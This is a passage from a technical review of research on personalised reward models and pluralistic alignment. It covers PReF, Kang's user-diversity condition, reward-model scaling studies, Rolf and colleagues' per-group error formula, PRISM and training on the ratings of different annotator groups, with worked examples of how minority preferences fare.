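A developer could also skip the weights and show a language model a user's past choices in its prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten choices and two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and accuracy was close to chance. This may be partly because the experiment used qualities that are hard to guess, such as an answer's use of adverbs. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, GPT-4o reached 63.9%. But Gemini did no better with ten examples (62.0%) than with none (63.4%), so it apparently made little use of them.

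Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models, must mispredict some new users in this situation, even with known features and unlimited answers. The network averages a user's choices and applies a fixed linear conversion to estimate the weights. With a single feature and pairs that always differ by 1, the average is 0.46 for a user with weight 1 and 0.96 for a user with weight 4. A conversion that is right for the first user gives the second a weight of about 2.1, so the network predicts a probability of 89% when the true probability is 98%.

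Sun and colleagues conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to new people from binary choices in the prompt, and they add response times as a remedy. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because it covers only one layer of a simplified network and the error comes from how this network processes the answers. Logistic regression can recover the correct weights from the same choices if the pairs are varied enough.

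### PReF, PAL and LoRe

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, played by GPT-4o. Each had two traits out of a list that included preferences for concise, formal or humorous answers. The researchers compared PReF with PAL and with variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a neural network to condense a user's answers into a short description for the reward model:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
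|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as AUC-ROC, but the table's caption labels them win rates. AUC-ROC measures how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses, and random guessing scores 50%. PReF's developers ran all three methods on a dataset they designed, so PAL's low scores are weak evidence about PAL in general.

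PReF also selects the questions it shows each new user, each time picking the pair for which its current estimate of the user's weights is least certain. Fifteen of these questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

On PRISM, responses chosen with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed instructions the participants had written themselves won only 61.9% of the time. However, PRISM's participants rarely judged the same responses, so the researchers had GPT-4o play the participants and simulate 50 users for each pair of responses. A language model also judged the final comparison. It's unclear how well the role-play captured the differences between individual participants.

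A small study with real people is more direct evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights and the other 15 to test them. Volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some almost always did, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the features didn't cover what they cared about.

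The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so the study covers little of the variety in a real population. It also lacked a control in which everyone received the same revised responses. Some revisions may simply have been better than GPT-4o's first attempt.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that PReF's features improved with more training data. They had expected more users and more response pairs to help, but because they varied the total amount of data, the result doesn't show how much the additional users contributed. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts new users' preferences better than the methods they compared it with and remains effective as the number of users grows.

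### Kang's diversity condition

Additional users can improve a feature only if their choices depend on it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) expresses this as a condition on the population. In each round of its setting, a random user from a fixed list submits a prompt and picks one of several responses. The learner then refits the features and everyone's weights and uses them to write the next responses. The learner is greedy, meaning it never tries responses just to learn more.

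Regret is the reward a user loses when the learner's top-ranked response isn't the user's real favourite, averaged over prompts and users. Bounded total regret never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the process runs, while logarithmic total regret keeps growing by about the same amount each time the number of rounds grows tenfold.

The danger is a model that has nearly the right user weights but the wrong features. Let g be the error in its feature scores for some response. User u's reward is then off by w_u · g, and the average squared error over all users is

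$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(w_u \cdot g)^2\right] = g^\top G\, g, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\left[w_u w_u^\top\right]$$

G is the second-moment matrix of the user weights. The user-diversity condition requires this quantity, averaged over responses, to exceed some fixed positive number for every such model that would cause regret. Otherwise, harmful errors in the features could have almost no detectable effect on people's choices.

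The condition is hard to check directly, but Kang proves that it holds whenever G has full rank, which means that every direction of error in the features affects at least some users' rewards. Kang also makes two technical assumptions, that the set of candidate models is closed and bounded and that every user's favourite response leads the next best by a minimum margin.

Under these assumptions, Kang's main theorem states that the greedy learner has bounded regret if the diversity condition holds. A companion theorem states that if the condition fails, regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class, whose members must keep giving all of the starting model's responses a reasonable chance. A third result is that, for learning from a fixed dataset instead of continuously, the number of answers needed to bring the expected regret below ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

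### When 5% of users care about something else

Suppose a population has 950 users who care only about the first of two features and 50 who care only about the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has full rank, so the diversity condition holds and total regret is bounded. But an error in the second feature adds only one-nineteenth as much to the average squared error as an equal error in the first.

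Now 4,000 more users of the first kind join, and G becomes diag(0.99, 0.01). The newcomers' choices don't depend on the second feature, so they add no evidence about it. If the total number of answers is fixed, there is less evidence than before, because the other 50 users now supply 1% of the answers instead of 5%.

Average regret hides the problem. Suppose the model is perfect for the majority but recommends the wrong response to the 50 minority users on 40% of their prompts, with a regret of 1 each time. Average regret falls from 0.02 to 0.004 when the newcomers arrive. By this measure the model is five times better, although nothing has changed for the minority.

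The newcomers would help if they cared even slightly about the second feature. With weights of (1, 0.5), each would add a quarter as much information about it as a member of the minority, so 4,000 of them would add as much as 1,000 minority members. Weights of (1, −0.5) would be just as useful, because G squares the weights. People who dislike what a minority likes can therefore help a model learn it, as Ana helps Carla, but people who are indifferent to it can't.

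The minority's share also affects how quickly the guarantee takes effect. For a fixed dataset of N answers, Kang bounds the probability of a model that causes regret by a constant times e^(−cN), where

$$c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\ln K + 2B)^2}$$

K is the number of responses in each choice, B is the largest possible reward, and γ is the smallest increase in average loss that a harmful model can cause. If a model is wrong only about a minority, γ is proportional to the minority's share of the answers. Suppose K is 2, B is 1, and the wrong model's loss on the minority's answers is 0.1 higher than it should be. If the group gives 50% of the answers, the bound falls by a factor of e with about every 370,000 answers. If it gives 5%, the same fall takes about 37 million. These are worst-case figures and real learning is surely faster, but a guarantee that regret will eventually stop growing may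 be of little use to a small group.

People missing from the population have no guarantee. If every user were of the first kind, G would be diag(1, 0), which doesn't have full rank. Regret could still be bounded for these users, because none of them would care about the second feature. If a newcomer did care about it, answering more questions wouldn't help, because the features would be frozen and no choice of weights could produce one the model had never learned.

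### Is the condition really necessary?

Kang presents user diversity as sufficient and necessary for efficient learning. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because the technical assumptions already seem to guarantee diversity. A model that recommends the wrong response to a user must predict that user's choices incorrectly, so enough answers from that user will reveal the error. The difference in predictions can't become arbitrarily small, because the set of candidate models is closed and bounded and each user's favourite response leads by a minimum margin. Kang's result for fixed datasets fits this reading, since it relies only on the two technical assumptions and not on diversity. If the argument is right, the theorem about logarithmic regret describes a case that can't occur under its assumptions. Diversity would then affect how fast a model learns, but not whether regret is bounded.

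The simulations don't settle the matter, because none includes a population in which the condition fails. In the online test, with ten users and ten features, Kang did only one run of 400,000 rounds at each of three settings of how strongly the learner favoured its top-ranked responses. Total regret rose by less than 1% over the second half of each run. If regret were proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, it would have risen by nearly 6%.

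The test with fixed datasets varied the number of users while the total number of answers stayed at 100,000:

| Users | Answers per user, on average | Smallest eigenvalue of G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 22.8 |

The smallest eigenvalue measures how easily the hardest-to-detect error in the features can be seen. It rose more than 180-fold, yet regret fell roughly exponentially with the amount of data in all three cases. The number of answers per user fell at the same time, so the test can't isolate the effect of diversity. The simulated weights also pointed in random directions, so additional users covered the features more evenly. In the population of 950 majority and 50 minority users, additional majority users make the coverage less even.

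The other experiments also lack such small minorities, so neither shows how well shared features work for a quality that only one person in twenty cares about. Every simulated user in the work of Barreto and colleagues has an equally strong opinion on all 13 qualities. In the PReF dataset, each attribute matters to 24 of the 84 users (29%).

### Evidence that personalisation often doesn't help

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. According to Kang, they found that models without personalisation often match or beat personalised ones, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the final responses.

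Kang replies that such conflicting results call for a theory of when data about individual users leads to better decisions, and offers the diversity condition as one. But Kang doesn't measure diversity in the data that Rezk and colleagues used, so the explanation is untested. If the condition holds almost automatically, it can't explain why personalisation works in some studies and fails in others.

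A simpler possibility is that real users often agree, in which case personalisation can improve little but still requires estimating everyone's weights. Barreto and colleagues encountered such agreement when they replaced their simulated users with existing reward models, which other developers had trained on real people's preferences. They used eight of these models for one dataset and ten for another. The models agreed so often that the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, personalisation matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The filter removed every pair on which only one or two models disagreed with the majority, so the smallest minority tested was three out of ten.

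## Scaling laws for reward models trained on varied preferences

Most of the experiments so far used at most a few hundred simulated users. Developers of large models need to know what happens with millions of preference pairs, and they can't afford to try every option at full size. They therefore train a series of smaller models, plot the error against the amount of data or the number of parameters, and extrapolate with a formula that fits the points. The usual formula is a power law:

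$$L(X) = c\,X^{-a} + L_\infty$$

L is the loss on a test set, and X is the amount of data or the size of the model. The constants c and a are fitted, and L_∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as X grows. Each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If a is 0.1, that fraction is about 7%, so halving the excess loss takes ten doublings, or roughly 1,000 times as much data. Power laws like this one summarise measurements, unlike the law Im and Li derived for the number of value clusters, which is a theorem.

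### Mixing five sources of preferences

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of varied preferences. It used five public sources of preference pairs: Anthropic's helpfulness judgments, Anthropic's harmlessness judgments, OpenAssistant conversations, WebGPT answers and OpenAI's summaries. For each base model, the researchers trained a separate reward model on each source and another on all five together, using about 40,000 pairs from each source.

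Their abstract announces a "scaling law", but they fitted no formula and didn't vary the amount of data. The evidence is a comparison of four model sizes. The accuracies below are averages over the five sources, calculated from the results for each one:

| Base model | Separate reward models | One mixed reward model | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
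| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Training on mixed preference data lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost three points but did not lower the accuracy of the two largest on average. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a larger model has enough capacity to accommodate diverse preferences.

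The average makes mixing look better for the largest model than it was, though. At 13 billion parameters, mixing lowered accuracy on four of the five sources by 0.6 to 1.6 points and raised it on WebGPT by 4.9. WebGPT was the smallest dataset, with about 17,000 original training pairs, which is probably why data from the other sources helped it most. Without WebGPT, the average change from mixing is −3.7 points for the smallest model and −1.6, −0.4 and −1.1 for the next three in order of size. Small models still lose the most, but the benefit of size seems to stop at seven billion parameters. Each accuracy also has a standard error of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 points, because there are only 900 to 2,400 test pairs per source, and the Llama models differ from the Pythia models in more than size.

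The sources also differ in their prompts. A request to summarise a Reddit post is easy to tell from a request for help with a crime, so a large model can recognise which source a pair comes from and apply that source's standard. Doing so takes capacity, which would explain why larger models lose less. But a pooled reward model of any size must give Ana and Carla the same score for the same answer about risk.

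Calibration didn't improve with model size. Zeng and colleagues measured it by sorting a reward model's predictions into ten bins by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averaging the differences. If a model is 90% confident about a set of pairs but right on 75% of them, its calibration error on those pairs is 0.15. Mixing the sources raised the error at every size, and the increase was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model. Such overconfidence matters for minorities because an exaggerated score difference can make a close split among annotators look nearly unanimous.

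### What the remedy does to a minority

Zeng and colleagues propose a training method called MORE, for multi-objective reward learning. Ordinary training gives each source a weight in proportion to its number of pairs. MORE chooses new weights for every batch:

1. Draw pairs from every source.
2. For each source, calculate the gradient of the loss for the reward model's final layer, which is the direction in which that source would push the layer.
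3. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.
4. Update the whole reward model with these weights.

A combined gradient is short when conflicting pushes cancel. Suppose a majority's data push the final layer in the direction (1, 1) and a minority's push it in the direction (1, −1), so the two groups agree about one quality and disagree about another. If the majority supplies 95% of the pairs, ordinary training moves the layer in the direction (1, 0.9), which is nearly what the majority wants. MORE weights the two groups equally and moves the layer in the direction (1, 0), so the model learns the shared preference and its treatment of the disputed quality doesn't change.

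The minority is better off than under ordinary training because the model no longer learns the opposite of the minority's preference. But the model doesn't learn that preference either, and it no longer learns the majority's.

MORE reduced the mixed reward model's calibration error from 0.057 to 0.046 at seven billion parameters and from 0.056 to 0.050 at 13 billion, with accuracy within a point of ordinary mixing. Zeng and colleagues then used the seven-billion-parameter reward models to pick training responses for a language model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the MORE version won 45% of comparisons with the ordinary version, lost 32% and tied the rest. These comparisons covered only helpfulness and harmlessness, the sources on which the method calibrates best.

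### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale, training preference models (another name for reward models) with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs. Paying annotators for that many comparisons would have cost too much, so the researchers used votes on public forums. For each question, they sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the one with more as preferred. If the asker had accepted an answer, that counted as an extra upvote.

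The researchers first trained a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The StackExchange model predicted 62.8% of human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The Quora model predicted 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%. The StackExchange model also did best on the other benchmarks, so they used only StackExchange data in the main experiment. This was a sensible way to find clean data, but it meant the main experiment covered the preferences of one community instead of three.

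Net vote counts hide disagreement before training begins. Suppose 60 users upvote a blunt answer and 40 downvote it, while five users upvote a bland one and nobody downvotes it. The net votes are 20 and 5, so the dataset records that people prefer the blunt answer but not that 40 users disliked it.

Training on more varied subjects made little difference. A model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted 62.9% of the Chatbot Arena choices, about the same as one trained on all of StackExchange. Oversampling rare programming topics didn't help either. Wang and colleagues infer that people in one forum community have consistent preferences across subjects. So a developer can add many subjects to a dataset without adding much information about how people differ.

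### Three kinds of test, three kinds of curve

Wang and colleagues measured the loss on 12 test sets throughout training and grouped the tests into three types. Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains an error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Objective tests have a verifiable answer, as in coding or mathematics. Subjective tests use preference labels from Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4.

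| Tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Power law | Power law | Power law |
| Objective (6) | No generalisation | Weak power law on two, rising loss on some harder ones | Steady improvement on all six |
| Subjective (3) | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

On the subjective tests, the loss levelled off early or even rose with more data. The smallest model differed clearly from the other two, but the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters did not differ notably from each other. This limits the earlier conclusion of Zeng and colleagues. Larger models can learn more standards when the prompt shows which standard applies, but here a tenfold increase in size did little to improve predictions of people's tastes.

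StackExchange voters usually favour the longer of two answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the pairs with a shorter winner then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the pairs with a longer winner stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues call the pairs with a longer winner majority-style and those with a shorter winner minority-style. These labels depend on answer length, not on who voted, so the result is less encouraging for minorities than it looks.

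The model could serve both because the text contained evidence of which answer was better. A reader can see the difference between a concise correct answer and a long confused one. These minorities consist of pairs judged by the same voters. When a minority of people make the opposite choice on the same pair, the text contains no further evidence for the model to use.

### Why didn't the subjective curves fall?

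Wang and colleagues attribute the lost points to style. As the model learned, the scores it gave depended less on length and formatting, but many of the test judges still liked long, heavily formatted answers. The model could therefore get better at judging content and still lose points on the test.

To check this, they added four measures of style to the reward model's score: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They fitted the weights of these measures to each test set, so that a judge's taste for long answers wouldn't count against the model. The results for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 changed considerably, and the 72-billion-parameter model now beat the seven-billion one except on GPT-4's labels, where it was slightly behind. But the curves still didn't fall with more training data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that other preferences conflict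 too. On HelpSteer2, the adjustment hardly changed the results.

Disagreement between annotators could instead explain why the loss curve flattens. When annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, predicting that split perfectly still gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50 to 50. The loss can therefore fall very little on a test set full of such pairs. Even if the pooled model learns the split among the people who supplied its data, it won't necessarily predict any one of them well.

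The training target can also differ from the preferences of the people in the test. Suppose 80% of forum voters prefer answer A to answer B, but only 60% of the test annotators do. An untrained model that gives A a 50% chance has a test loss of 0.693. As training raises its prediction to 60%, the loss falls to 0.673. Further training moves the prediction toward 80%, and the loss rises to 0.778, which is worse than before training. Throughout training, the model gets better at predicting forum voters. This fits the early levelling-off and the later rise.

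Disagreement among the test annotators can't fully explain the flat curves, because the curve was also flat for labels from GPT-4, which is a single judge. Disagreement is also an unlikely explanation for HelpSteer2 if Wang and colleagues used its first public version, which left out the examples with high disagreement. It fits Chatbot Arena best, where the judges are many anonymous visitors. A mismatch between forum voters and test judges, over style or something else, could explain the results on all three test sets.

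Individual annotators' choices in a dataset like HelpSteer2 could help explain why the overall loss stays flat. If more training lowers the loss on pairs where annotators were unanimous but not on pairs where they split, their disagreement is keeping the overall loss from falling. If the loss stays flat on unanimous pairs too, the annotators as a group want something different from what the forum voters want.

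Another comparison in the paper shows that the best amount of training data depends on the judge, differing by a factor of about 17 between two automatic benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had their models choose the best of 256 responses and scored the choices on both. Scores on Arena Hard, whose judging instructions call for concise answers, rose until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which calls for the best answer "from a human perspective" and tends to reward length, the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

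The forum data still had some use for subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without forum training beforehand. On the Chatbot Arena choices, with style controlled, forum training raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7% when the smaller dataset had about 7,000 pairs, and from 68.1% to 68.9% when it had 800,000. Methods based on shared reward features work in a similar way.

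Wang and colleagues argue that progress on subjective preferences depends less on scaling up forum data than on improving annotation and preference modeling, and the experiment supports this. They also want to minimise the influence of a small number of people's subjective views. This makes sense if those views are quirks of a hired annotation team, but a minority's preferences are also the views of a small number of people, and nothing in a pooled dataset can be used to tell the two apart.

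### Smooth curves from a single judge

Other studies, using more consistent targets, have found more regular scaling. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) presents POLAR, a method that pre-trains reward models to distinguish between the outputs of different language models. Its validation loss follows power laws in model size and computing power, with an R² of about 0.99 for both. Which model wrote a response is a matter of fact, so differences in taste do not raise the loss.

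In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), smaller reward models learn from 600 to 300,000 comparisons judged by a single 70-billion-parameter reward model. A formula with the square root of a logarithm fits the resulting gains in reward well across model sizes, even when the preferences are noisy. As in the earlier experiment with randomly swapped labels, noise is easier to handle than lasting disagreement because the judge's underlying preference stays the same.

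A good fit is also weaker evidence when there are few data points. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a regression with six coefficients to 16 configurations and warns that a high R² does not establish a universal law. The study did not repeat runs with independent random seeds, and it used the same learned evaluator to choose which checkpoints to include and to score the models.

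### A formula for one group's error

A curve for the whole population can fall while a minority's stays level. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give each group its own curve:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total number of examples. The term with σ_g covers what a model can learn only from the group, and the term with τ_g covers what it can learn from anyone. The exponents p and q set how quickly each term shrinks, and δ_g is the floor.

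Rolf and colleagues motivate the formula with a linear model in which two groups share the same weights but have different intercepts. Data from both groups help estimate the weights, but only a group's own data help estimate its intercept. Reward models with shared features and user-specific weights divide their parameters in much the same way.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, of which a 5% minority supplies 500, and let both exponents be ½. Consider two possible minorities, each with an error of 30% and a floor of 10%. One mostly wants what everyone wants, so 18 points of its error come from the shared term and 2 from its own term. The other has distinctive tastes, and the figures are reversed. The formula then gives these errors:

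| Change to the dataset | Pairs added | Error, mostly shared tastes | Error, distinctive tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Double only the majority's data | 9,500 | 24.9% | 29.4% |
| Double only the minority's data | 500 | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Double everyone's data | 10,000 | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Doubling everyone's data helps both minorities equally. The minority with shared tastes gains mainly from the majority's 9,500 new pairs, while the minority with distinctive tastes gets almost all its benefit from its own 500. A developer who collected the other 9,500 to help the distinctive minority would have wasted nearly all the money.

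The formula also gives the best share of the dataset to collect from a minority. If both groups have the same σ_g and the exponents are ½, the average error over the whole population is lowest when the 5% minority supplies about 12% of the data. The first few minority examples reduce error so much that even a developer who cares only about the average has reason to oversample the minority.

### How far the formula carries over to preferences

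Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets from outside language-model alignment: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census records. The results varied widely. For the photographs, a group's results depended almost entirely on its own data, and doubling those data cut the formula's own-data term by about 28% for the animal pictures. For reviews of history books, other groups' data also mattered, and doubling the group's own data cut the own-data term by only 5%.

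The fits were also unstable. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to work out what share each group should have in a later dataset. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost zero to 4% when the later dataset was the same size as the pilot, and from almost zero to 82% when it was eight times as large.

The film-review experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues allows a rough check on preference data. Their MaxMin models learn a group's rewards only from its own data, so they should follow the σ_g term. The gap between their score and the score achieved with the true rewards shrank from 0.22 at a minority share of 1% to 0.14 at 20%. A power law with an exponent of about 0.15 fits the gaps at all four shares to within 0.01. With shared features, the gap was smaller and shrank less, from 0.12 to 0.09. However, the groups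 were artificial, and the MaxMin scores on the maths problems do not follow such a curve.

The formula has a more basic flaw for minorities who contradict the majority. Because σ_g² and τ_g² cannot be negative, more data from anyone can never raise a group's predicted error. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their skin-lesion images. One source study contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. Removing that study raised the model's AUROC on the remaining studies from 0.890 to 0.905. They suggest that future versions of the formula should count the data from each of the other groups separately.

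Carla needs such a change because, in a pooled dataset, the majority's answers about risk increase the reward model's error on her preferences. Doubling everyone's data doesn't help her, and doubling just the answers of people like her helps only if those answers then outweigh the majority's.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) may help predict which groups need more data. It reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial to the model's accuracy on that group in some cases and irrelevant in others, and that we can predict which from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation. Carla and Ana can't be separated at all when the preference pairs are anonymous.

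## Changing who gives the feedback: PRISM and a 2026 training experiment

To find out whether Carla would gain from more annotators like her, researchers could change only who gives the feedback, then ask each group how well the resulting model suits it. Two studies each do half of this. Kirk and colleagues varied the people and measured how satisfied each group would be, but trained no models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on the ratings of different groups, but didn't ask the groups how well those models suited them.

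### Choosing a model for everyone else

PRISM links its 1,500 participants from 75 countries to 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. In each one, the participant wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Two subsamples of about 300 people each, one from the UK and one from the US, roughly match the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

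Training a model on each group's feedback was beyond the scope of the project. Instead, the researchers let samples of people choose among the 21 existing models:

1. Draw people at random, with replacement, from the US sample or from one group within it.
2. Average the ratings these people gave each model, and pick the model with the highest average.
3. Impose that model on everyone, and calculate its average rating among the whole US sample or among one part of it. This average is the welfare of those people.
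4. Repeat with new draws to see how often a poor choice comes up.

Four schemes drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, so they differ only in size. Three others drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 or older. Comparing these groups with the 100 people from the whole sample isolates the effect of composition.

Larger samples led to better choices of model. For any target average rating, a larger sample appears at least as likely as a smaller one to reach it, mostly because it estimates each model's average more precisely. Participants rated about 14 of the 21 models on average, so each model has about six raters in a sample of ten and about 63 in a sample of 100. Suppose two models truly differ by 5 points, and individual ratings scatter around each model's average with a standard deviation of 25. The better model would come out ahead 64% of the time with six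 raters per model and 87% of the time with 63.

Some of the advantage is built in, because the people who choose the model are also among those whose welfare is counted. A hundred draws from 300 people include about 28% of them, and a sample that included everyone would pick the best model by definition.

### When the average rises and a minority loses

The makeup of the group that chose mattered, even when its size stayed the same. The US sample as a whole did worse when 100 men chose than when 100 people from the full sample did. The people a scheme left out tended to do worse.

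Less intuitively, average welfare was apparently higher when 100 white people chose than when a representative group of 100 chose, yet non-white participants were worse off. Kirk and colleagues give this as an example of how an average can conceal a minority's welfare, but they don't explain why leaving people out should raise the average.

Sampling luck is one possible explanation. Suppose 70% of people rate model A 10 points above model B, and the other 30% rate B 15 points above A, with a standard deviation of 30 points within each group. A is better on average, but only by 2.5 points. If everyone in the sample rates both models, the results are:

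| Who chooses | Chance of choosing A | Average gain over B, everyone | Average loss from not getting B, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 representative people | 78% | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 representative people | 99% | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| 100 members of the majority | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 15.0 |

A sample of the majority almost always picks A, because its members clearly prefer it. With a representative sample, the difference to detect is only 2.5 points, so the result is wrong 22% of the time, which benefits the minority. As with a pooled reward model, recruiting more people in the same proportions only makes these errors rarer, and here that hurts the minority.

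Differences in subject matter could also contribute. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary participants talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 had the opposite pattern. A group may therefore favour a model because it is good at the group's subjects, even if everyone would judge the same answers alike. Kirk and colleagues note that their welfare analysis can't separate the effect of subject matter from differences in taste. A developer could address the first by collecting more prompts from the group, but would need the group's own judgments to address the second.

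Some regional differences in PRISM's model rankings may be due to chance because the groups are small. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. PRISM has only 118 participants from Africa and 60 from Asia, and even random samples of 100 people produced very noisy rankings.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. The most popular one in the US sample was people's first choice in 45% of the conversations where they saw it. That is well above the 25% or so that a typical model would get with four replies on the screen, but still less than half. The analysis also covers only finished models. If none of the 21 could write the kind of answer a group preferred, the group had no way to vote for it because the responses offered weren't varied enough.

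### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The 1,761 responses, all to gender-related prompts, came from an uncensored model that was sometimes told to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

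Men rated these responses "18% less toxic" than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are differences in odds. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives odds ratios of 0.82 for men and 1.44 for Black participants. If women called a response toxic 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that men did so about 35% of the time. Compared with liberals, conservatives had an odds ratio of 1.27 for emotional awareness.

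In the main experiment, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, with five responses each, so the comparison by ethnicity had at most 690 ratings per group.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses, with a number from 0 to 1 for toxicity and a yes or no for emotional awareness. The table shows the differences, averaged over the seven models, with approximate intervals worked out from the reported p-values:

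| Comparison | Score | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.012 to 0.086 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.019 to 0.073 |

The composition of the annotators changed the models' behaviour by a few points out of 100. The intervals apparently don't account for chance differences in which people took part. Training two models on random halves of the same group would have shown how much models differ when the composition is the same.

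### Different behaviour or better service?

The experiment doesn't establish that a model trained on one group's ratings served that group. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses using one definition of toxicity and one of emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but we can't infer from this what Black or conservative participants would have thought of the models trained on their ratings.

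For emotional awareness, Black participants and conservatives rated the original responses higher than white participants and liberals did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Higher ratings alone can't directly cause this, because DPO learns only which of two responses is better. If everyone in a group added a point to every rating, the preference pairs would stay the same.

There are at least two possible explanations. The groups may want the same things, but some may rate more generously and give many responses the top mark, which leaves fewer pairs with a clear winner and weakens training. Or the groups may want different things from an emotionally aware response, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of white participants and liberals.

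A better test would have members of both groups rate both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. If women preferred the model trained on women's ratings and men preferred the one trained on men's, each group would have benefited from its own data. If both groups preferred the same model, its training data would have been better for both.

### Keeping disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement among the raters of a response, this time using everyone's toxicity ratings. Every rule reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

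| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Take one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

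The amount of data also differed between the rules. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave roughly three times as many labels as taking a majority vote. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so the unanimous set probably contained only about 260 responses. Its small size alone may explain why the unanimous rule did so badly.

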